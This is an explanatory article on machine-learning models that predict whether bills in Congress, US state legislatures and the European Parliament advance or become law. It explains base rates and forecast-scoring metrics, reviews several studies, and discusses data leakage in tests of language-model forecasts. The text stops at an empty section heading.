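# Machine learning models of legislative outcomes and their reliability

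## How legislatures decide, and how predictions are scored

Legislative prediction uses statistical models to estimate whether a bill will become law, whether an amendment will survive, or how a member will vote. Academics build these models to study politics, and companies sell forecasts to clients who want early warning of new rules. Whether someone can use a prediction to change a law depends on who makes the decisions inside the legislature and on whether the forecasts are better than a simple guess.

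### A bill in the US Congress

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill in Congress. The bill then has until the end of the current two-year term to become law. Each term is called "a Congress" and is numbered. The 118th Congress ran from January 2023 to January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the next steps.

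Each chamber sends a new bill to the committee that covers its subject. The committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which of the many bills get any attention. A chosen bill may have a hearing, where outside witnesses testify. The most important step is the markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill (recommend it to the full chamber). Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority in favor.

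Reported bills join a list of measures eligible for floor action (consideration by the full chamber), and many never get any further. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which bills to bring up, most of them under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For most of the rest, the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats, writes special terms that usually limit which amendments members may offer. Senate leaders have less control. A single senator can block a request to take up a bill by unanimous consent, and ending debate on most questions requires three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes.

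House members decide some votes by voice, which leaves no record of how each member voted. In many others, called roll-call votes, an electronic system records each member's choice by name. Models of how individual legislators behave rely on these records.

Both chambers must pass identical text. Often one accepts the other's bill; if not, they trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and seldom succeeds.

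A bill can pass with text that has little to do with the version introduced. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, gives the example of H.R. 3590, which was introduced as a short bill on housing taxes for service members. Congress replaced its contents and passed it as the 906-page Affordable Care Act.

### How many bills become law

Most bills introduced in the 118th Congress did not get past committee. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) covers the first year and the *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) the second. Together they count 16,554 bills and joint resolutions introduced (joint resolutions can also become law). Committees in the chamber of origin reported about 1,400 of these measures, and 962 passed that chamber. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists the resulting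 public laws, numbered up to 274.

That gives a base rate for enactment of about 1.7% from introduction and 28% from passage in the first chamber. Any claim about a model's success therefore needs to include the starting point, because it is much easier to forecast outcomes for bills that have passed the House than for bills that have just been introduced. More than nine in ten measures in these figures stop before a committee reports them. In most of those cases a chair never took the bill up, and there is no recorded vote to explain why.

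The base rate changes over time. Nay counted 2,513 laws among nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, or about 4%, the figure most often cited for models of Congress. The tables in Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024) show that laws came to about 12.6% of measures introduced in 1947–48, 3.8% in 1967–68, 7.9% in 1987–88 and 2.4% in 2021–22. The recent fall is almost entirely due to an increase in the number of bills. Congress passed 383 laws in 2001–02 and 365 in 2021–22, while the number of measures introduced rose from about 9,100 to about 15,200.

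For the current 119th Congress, the National Archives' *Public Laws* had reached number 149 by November 23, 2026. It is too early to calculate a base rate from that number, because the term runs until January 2027 and Congress passes many laws in its last weeks. Of the 274 laws of the 118th Congress, 138 were approved on or after December 1, 2024. The Erdős Institute's *118th Congress Project* (2024), a student data science exercise, had this problem. Its data stopped on June 1, 2024, when 64 of 15,366 bills had become law. That is 0.4%, about a quarter of the final rate, and some of the bills counted as failures later passed.

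Enactment is also a crude measure of what Congress does. Around 40 of those 138 late laws only name a post office, and another is the 794-page annual defense act, yet each counts as one success. When Congress folds a bill into a larger one, the original bill appears in the data as a failure, although its text is now law. The Fulcrum, a news site, points out that simple counts of laws miss the many bills bundled this way.

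### The European Parliament

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the starting text, and members of the European Parliament put much of their effort into amending it. The Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* describes the process used for the great majority of EU lawmaking. A proposal goes to a lead committee, which appoints a rapporteur. The rapporteur holds an influential post, drafting the committee's report and leading the work on the file. The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to coordinate their own amendments.

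Committee members then propose changes, and the committee votes on them. Other committees with an interest in the subject can send suggestions. The finished report goes to the plenary, the full Parliament, which can adopt, amend or reject the proposal by a simple majority of votes cast. The proposal then goes to the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. If the Council accepts the Parliament's position, the proposal becomes law. If it does not, there can be a second reading, at which the Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members (361 of 720) to amend or reject the Council's version. There can then be a third reading, in which the two sides negotiate a joint text.

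The later stages are now almost never used. During the 2019–2024 term, the Parliament and the Council agreed on every file at first reading or at an early second reading, where the Parliament approves the Council's text without amendment. Most of the bargaining over wording therefore takes place in committee and in negotiations between the institutions, before any final vote.

The committee stage is unusually well documented, but the Parliament does not publish the votes on individual edits. In *War of Words*, Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran (2020) therefore compared about 450,000 edits proposed between 2009 and 2019 with the committees' final documents, and counted an edit as accepted if it appeared there. By that test, committees accepted 37.7% of edits in the 2009–2014 term and 25.7% in the next term.

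### What the models predict, and how they learn

Researchers have tried to predict four things:

- the fate of a bill;
- the fate of an amendment;
- one member's vote;
- one member's influence on another.

The evidence available for checking predictions differs a good deal in quality. Official records show whether a bill became law and how each member voted in a roll call. For EU amendments, researchers have to reconstruct the outcome. If two senators vote alike, one may have persuaded the other, they may agree, or they may both be following the same party leader. A model can estimate influence between each pair of members, but there is no official record of influence to check those estimates against.

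Researchers usually predict the outcomes of bills, amendments and votes with supervised learning. They assemble past cases and describe each by features such as the sponsor's party, the committee, the number of co-sponsors or the words of the text. Each case also has a label, which is its known outcome (enacted or not, yes or no). A program then adjusts a formula until its predictions from the features match the labels as closely as possible. The cases the program learns from are called the training data.

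A good fit to the training data proves little, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in that data. This is called overfitting. In the student project on the 118th Congress, the model for bills that had passed the House identified every bill that became law in the reported training results. On the test data, which was kept out of training, it identified 57%. The students concluded that the model had probably overfitted, because they had few laws and many features.

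How the researcher picks the test data matters just as much. The easier method is a random split, in which the researcher shuffles all the bills and holds back, say, a fifth for testing. The training data then contain bills from the same months as the test bills, under the same leaders and sometimes with nearly identical text. A model can learn that one committee chair was productive in 2013 and get credit for predicting other bills that chair moved that year, using information a real forecaster would not have had. The stricter method is to train on earlier years and test on later ones. Nay did this seven times, testing on each Congress from the 107th to the 113th after training on earlier ones. Such a test can also show how a model performs when control of a chamber changes and old patterns stop holding, which a random split largely hides.

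Even a test on later years can be unreliable if it includes information that a forecaster would not have had at the time, a problem called leakage. A bill's text can cause this. In Nay's data, the latest version of 87% of bills was the one introduced, because those bills never advanced. A substantial rewrite is therefore a sign that a bill has already made progress. Using the rewritten text is fair only if the forecast is dated after the rewrite, not on the day the bill was introduced.

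### Scoring a forecast

Suppose 4 of 100 bills become law, roughly the rate in Nay's data, and three forecasters give each bill a probability of enactment. The first always predicts failure, a probability of 0%. The second knows only the base rate and gives every bill 4%. The third has some real information and gives 10 bills 30% each and the other 90 bills 1% each. Of the 4 bills that become law, 3 are among those 10 and 1 is among the other 90.

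| Forecast | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Skill (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fails" every time | 96% | 0.50 | 0.040 | infinite | −4% |
| Base rate, 4% each | 96% | 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.168 | 0% |
| Informed, 30% or 1% | 96% | 0.84 | 0.031 | 0.116 | 20% |

Accuracy is the share of cases where the predicted outcome was right, normally counting any probability above 50% as a "yes". None of the three forecasts goes above 50%, so all three count as predicting "fails" and are right 96 times out of 100. The first is useless for deciding which bills to watch, since it misses every law, yet it has the same accuracy as the informed forecast. Nay criticized a "never enact" model for the same reason, and so scored probabilities instead.

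AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a forecast ranks bills. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The 4 successes and 96 failures here form 384 such pairs. The two constant forecasts tie on all of them and get 0.5, the same as guessing. The informed forecast scores 322 out of 384, or 0.84, and a perfect ranking would score 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the bills, so halving every probability in the informed forecast would leave its AUC at 0.84, even though the probabilities would then be far too low. A forecast with a good AUC can also produce many false alarms, and 7 of the informed forecast's 10 favorites fail.

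The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a law and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. "Fails" is off by a full 1 on each of the 4 laws and by nothing on the rest, so it scores 4/100 = 0.040. The base-rate forecast is off by 0.96 on each law and by 0.04 on each failure:

(4 × 0.96² + 96 × 0.04²) / 100 = 0.0384

The difference is tiny, which is typical of rare events. Most of the bills are easy to predict, so a forecaster can improve the average score only by doing better on the few hard ones.

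Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. A bill that became law after a 30% forecast adds 1.2 to the total before averaging, and one with a 1% forecast adds 4.6. One with a 0% forecast adds infinity, so a single such error makes the whole score infinite. One of Nay's simpler models, which used only bill titles, has an infinite log loss because it gave probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

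A forecast is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the bills given a 30% chance should pass. The informed forecast is well calibrated by this measure (3 of 10, and 1 of 90). The base-rate forecast is also well calibrated, but it cannot distinguish one bill from another, so calibration alone is not very useful. A model can also easily lose calibration when passage rates change. One that learned from the Congresses of 2001–2015 and still expected 4% of bills to pass would have overestimated the passage rate by more than half in 2023–24.

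Skill puts a score next to that of a baseline, the simple guess that a model has to beat. It is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes:

skill = 1 − (model's score / baseline's score)

Relative to the base-rate forecast, the informed forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.0309/0.0384, or about 20%. The "fails" forecast has a skill slightly below zero. Under log loss, the informed forecast's skill is 31%, so the reported skill depends on which score a researcher chose.

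Skill scores are needed because raw scores cannot be compared between data sets. A forecaster who knew nothing about individual bills could give every bill the 118th Congress's base rate of 1.7% and get a Brier score of about 0.016, half the informed forecaster's score in the example above.

The right baseline also depends on what the model predicts. For bills, it can be the past enactment rate, which Nay calculated separately for the House and the Senate. For roll-call votes, a sensible baseline is to assume that everyone votes with their party. For the EU edits of 2014–2019, always predicting "rejected" would have been right about 74% of the time. An accuracy of 80% would beat that baseline by about six points, but on bills in Congress it would be far worse than always predicting "fails".

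## Predicting whether a bill will advance or become law

Most bills in Congress die in committee. In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012) set out to predict which ones survive. They collected the 51,762 bills introduced in the House between January 1993 and January 2011. Committees reported 13.2% of these bills, and close to 90% of the reported bills that came up for a roll-call vote passed.

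### Survival in committee

Yano and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest forms of supervised learning. The program gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features a bill has, and converts the total into a probability:

probability of survival = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of zero corresponds to a 50% probability of survival, and the model predicts survival for any higher total. During training, a penalty on large weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, which keeps the model small enough for a person to read. The model was trained on bills from eight Congresses and tested on the 6,571 House bills of the next one, the 111th (2009–2010). Both training and testing used the text of bills as introduced.

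The first version did not use the bills' text. It had 3,731 yes-or-no features, mostly about the sponsor's party, home state and identity, and whether the sponsor sat on the committee or chaired it. Membership of the majority party had the largest effect on the predictions. Over the nine Congresses, bills from majority-party sponsors survived roughly two to five times as often as bills from minority-party sponsors. Yet this version got 11.8% of the test bills wrong, compared with 12.6% for predicting that every bill dies. The gain is small partly because even a majority-party sponsor's bill usually dies. A feature can double a bill's chances of survival but leave them well under 50%, so the model still predicts that the bill will die.

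Yano and colleagues left the identity of a bill's committee out of their model because including it made the forecasts worse, even though committees report very different shares of their bills (Appropriations reports about half, the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee 7%). They suspected that what a model learns about a committee in one Congress carries over poorly to the next. Splitting the bills into training and test sets at random, rather than by Congress, would probably have hidden this problem.

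They then added the text in three ways, each based on a different idea of how committees decide:

- Committees may respond to the type of bill. Using 14,528 bills that political scientists had labeled by hand, the team trained classifiers to recognize trivial, recurring and important bills. The error fell only to 11.7%.
- Committee members may vote on a bill much as they voted on similar bills in the past. The team estimated each member's vote by comparing the new bill's wording with bills on which that member had cast a recorded vote. The error fell to 10.9% with the whole committee's estimated votes and to 10.8% with the chair's alone, which fits the common view that the chair's preferences count most.
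- The words themselves may carry the information. With individual words from the body, and words and word pairs from the title, the error fell to 9.8%.

Combining all three gave an error rate of 9.6%. Of the 6,571 bills, 828 survived committee. The full model identified 314 of them, missed the other 514 (62%), and wrongly predicted survival for 120 bills that died. Its predictions of survival were therefore right 72% of the time. It made 634 errors in total, 23% fewer than the 828 made by predicting that every bill would die in committee. The improvement was about the same size when Yano and colleagues repeated the test on the 109th and 110th Congresses.

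The words that predicted survival came mostly from minor legislation. "Designate" and "located" appear in the titles of bills that name federal buildings, and "interior" and "resources" probably reflect uncontroversial transfers of land. Words such as "energy", "security" and "human" predicted that a bill would die. Yano and colleagues suggest that legislators often sponsor bills on such subjects to take a public position and don't expect them to succeed. "Internal revenue" also predicted death, in part because committees fold many tax proposals into bigger bills. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024), an academic research group, found that 7% of the Senate bills of 2017–2018 that got beyond committee became law inside other acts. "Speaker" predicted death only because the House reserves the first ten bill numbers for its Speaker, and the data included unused numbers as bills that had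 died.

### Nay's model of enactment

Nay tried to predict which bills introduced in the House and Senate would become law. The method starts with word2vec, a program that gives every word a list of numbers, called a vector, by training a small neural network to guess a word from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The trained network can also score how well a new sentence fits its training text. Nay trained separate networks on enacted bills and on failed bills, then used both to score each sentence of every bill in the test.

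Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns the two scores into a chance of enactment:

P(enacted | sentence) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Here π is the share of bills from the same chamber that became law in earlier Congresses, a is the probability of the sentence under the enacted-bill network, and b is its probability under the failed-bill network. If π is 4% and a sentence is ten times as probable under the enacted-bill network as under the failed-bill network, the formula gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.96), or 29%. Nay averaged the results for all the sentences in a bill to get one forecast from its text, and made another from its title.

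These two forecasts then became features alongside information about the bill's context, including the share of the chamber held by the sponsor's party, the sponsor's years in Congress and committee rank, the number of co-sponsors, the month of introduction, and the bill's subject and length.

Three models used the combined features. A random forest builds many decision trees, each on a random sample of the bills, and combines their predictions. A gradient boosted machine builds its trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The third model is a logistic regression similar to the one Yano and colleagues used. A final model learned how much weight to give each of the three, a method called stacking. It learned the weights from the three models' predictions on training bills left out of their own training, so a model gained no advantage by memorizing its training cases.

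Nay's tests on later Congresses covered 68,863 bills. Nay ran each test twice, once on the bills as introduced and once on the latest versions of their text and other details. The skill figures below are calculated from the rounded Brier scores.

| Information used | AUC | Brier score | Skill (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0% |
| As introduced: text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0% |
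| As introduced: context only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 11% |
| As introduced: text and context | 0.85 | 0.029 | 17% |
| Latest version: text only | 0.93 | 0.027 | 23% |
| Latest version: context only | 0.87 | 0.028 | 20% |
| Latest version: text and context | 0.96 | 0.021 | 40% |

On the day of introduction, the full model's error is about a sixth lower than the baseline's, a real improvement for a rare event. Its AUC of 0.85 makes it useful for sorting thousands of bills. Nay told the Centre for Public Impact, a nonprofit that works on government, that people inside the legislative process in Washington doubted the model's predictive power, but that ranking the roughly 10,000 bills pending by the end of each Congress would save a lot of time.

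Forecasts based only on the text of a new bill ranked bills better than chance, but their probabilities were no more accurate than the base rate. Forecasts based only on the original title ranked bills fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, which was higher than the full text's. But their probabilities were much less accurate than the baseline's, with a Brier score of 0.047 compared with 0.035 (lower is better).

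Having a sponsor in the majority party raised a bill's predicted chance of enactment considerably, especially at introduction, and having a longer-serving sponsor raised it too. Nay also looked for words typical of enacted and failed bills on selected subjects. For House climate bills, "impacts" and "effects" were typical of enacted bills, while "warming" and "temperature" were typical of failed ones. Nay warns that the estimated effects of features are not causal, so changing a bill's wording would not necessarily improve its chances.

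### What the latest text gives away

The model's skill rises from 17% to 40% when it uses the latest version of each bill. Most of that gain probably reflects how far bills had progressed rather than better analysis of their policy content, since most of the 13% of bills with a new version had already advanced.

A rough calculation shows how much it helps to know whether a bill has a later version. Suppose all 2,513 laws in Nay's data came from the 13% of bills that had one. A forecaster who knew only which bills those were could give each of them a 28% chance of becoming law and the rest zero. The resulting Brier score would be about 0.026, a skill of 25%. Nay's full model had a lower skill at introduction, even though it used the text, the sponsor and other variables.

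The model could pick up signs of a bill's progress in several ways. Greater length lowered the forecast for bills as introduced but raised it for the latest versions, since bills that advance tend to grow. Similarly, a date in the second year of a Congress means only that the bill was introduced late if it is the date of the original text, but on the latest version it can mean that someone has updated the bill.

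The forecast for H.R. 3590, the housing tax bill that became the Affordable Care Act, depended on which version of the text the model used. The model gave the original bill a 23% chance of enactment and the final version 60%, against a base rate of 5%. A reader in 2009 could not have known from the original text that health reform was coming. By the time the final version existed, Congress had already chosen this bill to carry the reform, so the 60% forecast would have given a client very little warning.

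The model did better on the 2009 economic stimulus act. It gave the bill a 52% chance of becoming law at introduction and 55% with the final text, so the early version already had most of the signs of success. The model also did well on the 296 other bills with the Affordable Care Act's name in their titles, all of which failed. It gave them an average chance of 3% at introduction, and with the latest text it gave 96% of them a chance below the base rate.

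### Floor action in the states

State legislatures provide far more bills to learn from than Congress does, and their bills advance more often. In *How Predictable is Your State?*, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018) gathered over a million bills from the 50 states and Washington, D.C. All three worked at FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative tracking and forecasts. They predicted whether a bill would receive floor action, defined as a recorded floor vote or passage in the first chamber. On average, 41% of a state's bills did, but the rate ranged from about 12% in New Jersey to 75% in Arkansas. The rate was 13% in the data they collected on Congress for comparison.

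Because each legislature has its own rules, Eidelman and colleagues built separate models for each chamber in each state. As in Nay's work, a fourth machine learning model combined the predictions of three others. The only text they used was each bill's official title and description, which usually totaled fewer than 40 words. They also scored legislators on how many bills they had sponsored and how far those bills had advanced. The baseline always predicted the more common outcome in each state, which was failure in some states and reaching the floor in others.

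| Information used | Accuracy | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Text only | 73% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Sponsors only | 76% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Committee and bill details | 81% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Sponsors, committee and bill details | 85% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Everything at introduction | 86% | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Later procedural events added | 94% | 0.16 | 0.97 |

Using everything known at introduction, the models made 14 errors per 100 bills, compared with 32 for the baseline. Adding the text to the other features accounted for about one percentage point of that improvement. The researchers suggest that a bill's subject may matter less than who sponsors it and where it goes. The text may also have added little because the models used only the title and description, a few dozen words for bills that averaged 11,000.

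The increase to 94% resembles the increase in Nay's results. The added features cover events up to floor action, including amendments, votes, readings and whether a committee had recommended the bill. A committee's recommendation is the last big obstacle before the floor, so a model given this information has much less left to predict. Eidelman and colleagues call the 86% result arguably the more important one because it uses information available at introduction.

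Both figures come from an easier test than Nay's. Eidelman and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation: they divided the bills into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Bills from the same session could therefore appear in both the training and test data, which gives a model the same unfair help as a random split. Some features may also contain information from after a bill was introduced. One is the current status of a companion bill (a matching bill elsewhere in the legislature), and others depend on legislators' success records. Unless the researchers cut off all of these at the date of introduction, they include later events. The 86% figure therefore measures how well the features sort bills from known sessions, and is probably too high for a future session.

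The most useful features vary widely between states. Eidelman and colleagues measured a feature's usefulness by how much it contributed to a model's predictions. In the models that used only sponsor information, majority-party sponsorship accounted for 10% of the explanatory power in Kentucky and 7% in Wisconsin, where it ranked near the top. In Texas, where parties are weaker, it ranked near the bottom. Support from both parties was among the five or so most useful features in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but ranked below 200th in Wisconsin, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. Colorado's model relied most on the number of sponsors, and Arkansas's on the sponsors' past success.

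Committee membership mattered in many states. In the models built on committee and bill details, having sponsors on the committee accounted for more than 10% of the explanatory power in Delaware, Connecticut, Maine and South Dakota. Text alone improved accuracy by 15 points or more in Oregon, Oklahoma and Tennessee, but did worse than the baseline in Connecticut, Wyoming and Idaho. A lobbyist or analyst moving to a new state would therefore have to relearn many of the signs of a promising bill.

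### Smaller data sets and simple guesses

Researchers elsewhere often have only a few hundred bills. In *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya*, Babafemi and Akinfaderin (2020) used 460 bills introduced in the Kenyan parliament between 2009 and 2019, of which 65 became law. They held back 30% of the bills for testing and combined two learning programs with a third. The inputs were each bill's sponsor, date and subject, and word vectors for its text. The final model was right 81% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.15.

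Both figures are worse than a simple guess would produce. Since 395 of the 460 bills failed, always predicting "not enacted" would be right about 86% of the time, and giving every bill the base rate of 14% would score about 0.12, assuming the test bills had the same mix as the whole set. The AUC of 0.73 suggests that the model found some useful pattern. One likely reason for the poor probabilities is that Babafemi and Akinfaderin added artificial examples of enacted bills to the training data to balance the two outcomes, and a model trained on such data tends to predict too many successes. They also found that the month of introduction was the most useful feature and the bill's text the least useful, but with only about 20 laws in the test data, either ranking could easily change in a new sample.

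Newer work has the same problem. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025), which models climate lobbying with differential equations, gives no baseline when it cites an earlier classifier that predicted bill passage in Congress with 80.13% accuracy. That accuracy would be respectable if the test had equal numbers of bills that passed and bills that failed, but poor on a normal mix of introduced bills.

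### Language models and bills they have already seen

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can predict whether a bill will pass from a description of it, without special training. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016. Its predictions were correct for 91.2% of the bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate. Only 7.4% of the bills had passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate, at 92.6% and 94.0%.

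Even a much better score would have been hard to trust, because these models learn from enormous collections of internet text, which can include old bills and accounts of what happened to them. Ludwig and colleagues checked for this kind of leakage by giving GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description and asking for the rest. It reproduced 344 descriptions exactly, and still reproduced 330 when told to ignore everything after the bill's introduction. Accuracy at this base rate cannot show whether GPT-4o's memory improved its forecasts, but the test clearly did not measure how well it forecasts unseen bills.

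Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a model whose trained weights are public and fixed, and testing it only on documents that appeared after the weights were published. A model published in early 2027 could be tested fairly on bills introduced after that date, but most of their outcomes would not be known until the end of the Congress. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4o, but they have also been trained on more recent text, so fewer past bills can be used to test them fairly.

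In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared language-model forecasts with a strong simple rule on 99 bills about AI from several governments, of which 38 were adopted and 61 failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted bills predicted correctly and the share of failed bills predicted correctly. Always guessing "fails" scores 0.50 on this measure, however few bills are adopted.

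A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal bill scored 0.86, because federal AI bills rarely pass. A language model given the bill's summary and provisions did worse, scoring 0.80. Adding a list of earlier events connected with the bill raised the model's score to 0.89. All of the gain came from the 36% of bills that had any recorded events.

Those events may contain leakage of their own. Le and colleagues drew them from published expert analyses, and in a check of 50 policies, they found that 229 of the events they had kept came from analyses published after the date of the bill. An analyst writing later may already know how the bill fared and choose which background events to mention accordingly. The highest score, 0.96, came from a system in which eight copies of a language model discussed each bill before a final prediction. In that system, 64% of the bills were dated before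 the models finished training. Le and colleagues do not treat any of the passage results as a fully controlled forecasting test.

The choice of bills also made the task unrealistic. Le and colleagues started with 173 proposals and kept the 99 that had reached a clear outcome. Most AI bills in the United States never reach one. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a 2025 analysis of AI bills in Congress, found that only 4.23% had passed or been voted down. Le and colleagues searched the records of the 114th to 119th Congresses and found 558 bills with AI-related titles, of which 14 (2.5%) had become law, though the 119th Congress had not finished. Of their 99 test bills, 38% had been adopted.

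## Predicting which amendments are adopted

Someone who cares about one clause in a bill needs to know more than whether the bill will pass. Kristof and colleagues tried to predict which changes to the Commission's wording the European Parliament's committees accept. They collected 237,177 amendments from the 2009–2014 and 2014–2019 terms, whereas the largest earlier study they cite covered about 5,000.

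The amendments belong to 1,889 dossiers. A dossier is one committee's work on one proposal, either the lead committee's report or an opinion from another committee, so a single law can have several.

### From amendments to edits

One amendment can change several parts of a passage, and a committee may keep some changes and drop others. Kristof and colleagues therefore used a program that compares the original and amended wording and treats each continuous run of inserted, deleted or replaced words as a separate edit. This produced 449,493 edits, just under two per amendment.

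For example, the Commission's proposal on tobacco products said that additives needed for manufacturing "should be allowed", provided that they did not give the product a characteristic flavor. Three Polish members proposed changing "should" to "shall", a German member proposed changing "should be" to "is", and all four proposed deleting the condition about flavor. The program merges the identical deletions into one edit with four authors. The other two edits conflict because they overlap, so the committee could accept at most one of them, but it rejected all three edits.

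Every edit also competes with the status quo, the Commission's original wording. The full data set contains about 267,000 contests. In roughly 64% of them, a single edit competes only with the status quo. In the rest, two or more edits also compete with each other.

Because votes on individual edits weren't published, the researchers labeled an edit accepted if the committee's final document contained the same text or a close match (a similarity score of at least 0.9). This method is probably reliable for edits that a committee copied directly, but it would count an edit as rejected if the committee adopted the idea in different words. The labels also give a corrected typo the same weight as a new legal duty.

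### Skill and inertia

The original model gives each member a number called skill and each dossier a number called inertia, its resistance to change. The probability that the committee accepts edit A over its rivals B, C and so on is:

P(A) = exp(skill of A) / [exp(skill of A) + exp(skill of B) + … + exp(inertia + bias)]

The skill of an edit is the sum of its authors' skills, and the bias is a constant shared by all dossiers. The function exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, which turns any score into a positive weight. An edit's chance of adoption is its share of the total weight. The last term is the weight of the status quo. Training fits the skills, inertias and bias to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible, with a penalty on large values to limit overfitting.

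In a second version of the model, Kristof and colleagues added a bonus to an edit's skill if one of its authors was the dossier's rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text. The estimated bonus for the 2014–2019 term was 1.31, which multiplies the odds of adoption by exp(1.31), or about 3.7, when an edit has no rivals. An ordinary edit with a 25% chance of adoption has odds of 1 to 3. The same edit from an equally skilled rapporteur would have odds of 3.7 to 3, or a chance of about 55%.

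If there is also a rival edit with a weight of 1, the ordinary edit's chance is 1/5, or 20%. The rapporteur's bonus raises that to 48%, while the rival's chance falls from 20% to 13% and the status quo's from 60% to 39%.

Inertia varies widely between dossiers. Members proposed 96 edits to a technical dossier on transportable pressure equipment, none of which overlapped, and the committee accepted 97% of them. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, received 3,154 edits with 1,298 conflicts, and 9% succeeded. In the 2014–2019 term, the dossiers with the highest inertia included the screening of foreign investment and the copyright directive, where committees accepted 2.6% of edits. The three with the lowest inertia were all opinions, which matter less because the full Parliament never votes on them.

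Because of these differences, a forecaster who knows how a committee treated most edits to a file can predict the rest fairly well. The differences also make inertia hard to use in advance, because the model learns a file's inertia from the outcomes of edits to that file.

### What the rapporteur's advantage means

The bonus of 1.31 for rapporteurs is an association and may not be causal. A rapporteur negotiates with the other political groups and might propose only changes that already have majority support. Some of a rapporteur's edits might also be technical corrections that nobody opposes, which the original model cannot identify because it ignores the text. A lobbyist who persuaded a rapporteur to sign an edit would therefore not necessarily raise its chance of adoption from 25% to 55%.

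Other evidence suggests that rapporteurs have limited influence. Costello and Thomson (2010), in *The policy impact of leadership in committees*, drew on interviews with people who had followed EU negotiations closely and found that the position of the Parliament's median member, the one in the middle of the range of opinion, affected the Parliament's view of a proposal more than any characteristic of the rapporteur did. Rapporteurs did influence files that the Parliament and Council settled early, which is now the normal procedure.

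Steinecke (2022), in *Shadows as leaders?*, analyzed 1,524 committee amendments and found that shadow rapporteurs, who follow a file for the other political groups, also shaped committee reports. The War of Words models have no feature for this role, so a member who often serves as a shadow rapporteur could get a high skill score that partly reflects the role.

### Adding features and text

In *War of Words II*, Kristof, Suresh and colleagues (2021) added three kinds of information to the model. The first is explicit features, or facts about the members, the edit and the dossier. These include a member's nationality, political group and gender, the length of an edit and where in the law it falls, whether it comes with a written justification, and which committee is in charge.

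The rapporteur's role was the most useful explicit feature. For 2014–2019, it alone reduced the model's cross-entropy (log loss) by 0.027, compared with 0.049 for all the explicit features together. Nationality, political group and gender together reduced the loss by only about 0.010, perhaps because the model already had a separate skill score for each member. Hurka (2013) had earlier examined 550 amendments in the environment committee in *Changing the output*, and also concluded that a member's left–right position did not decide whether that member could change the committee's text.

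In the full model, the rapporteur's bonus for 2014–2019 is 1.19, which multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Most of the association therefore remains after controlling for wording and other features, though these features do not measure whether an edit already had support when the rapporteur proposed it.

The other explicit features have much smaller effects. Amendments with a written justification have about 8% higher odds of acceptance, and those that insert words do somewhat better than those that replace them. Kristof and colleagues estimate that a Latvian woman in the center-right European People's Party would have the best chances, other things being equal, but the estimated odds for women and men differ by only about 2%, which is too little to be of practical use.

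The second addition is a set of latent features, which the program infers from past outcomes. An expert on fisheries may have little influence on research policy, but the original model gives a more skilled member the advantage on every subject. The extended model gives each member and each dossier a list of 20 numbers, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. A high total raises the predicted chance that the member's edits to that dossier are adopted. The numbers have no preassigned meaning, but dossiers on related subjects, such as defense and crime, tended to get similar lists.

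The third addition is text. The program learns a vector for each word and word pair, much as Nay's model did for words, with separate vectors for inserted words, deleted words and words in the surrounding passage. It also uses the proposal's title. Inserting "should", which makes a recommendation, predicted acceptance, while inserting "must", which creates an obligation, predicted rejection. Edits to passages that mentioned firearms, terrorists or fingerprints tended to fail, possibly because those laws were controversial.

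These word lists are easy to overinterpret. Kristof and colleagues examined the 50 most predictive terms at each end of a ranking of more than 10,000, and many of those terms have no obvious meaning. Even if changing "must" to "should" improved an edit's chances, it would also turn a duty into a suggestion, which may defeat the purpose of the edit. An anonymous reviewer worried that the findings could help someone manipulate the process. The researchers replied that their correlations do not imply a causal relationship that an attacker could use.

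### Familiar laws and new ones

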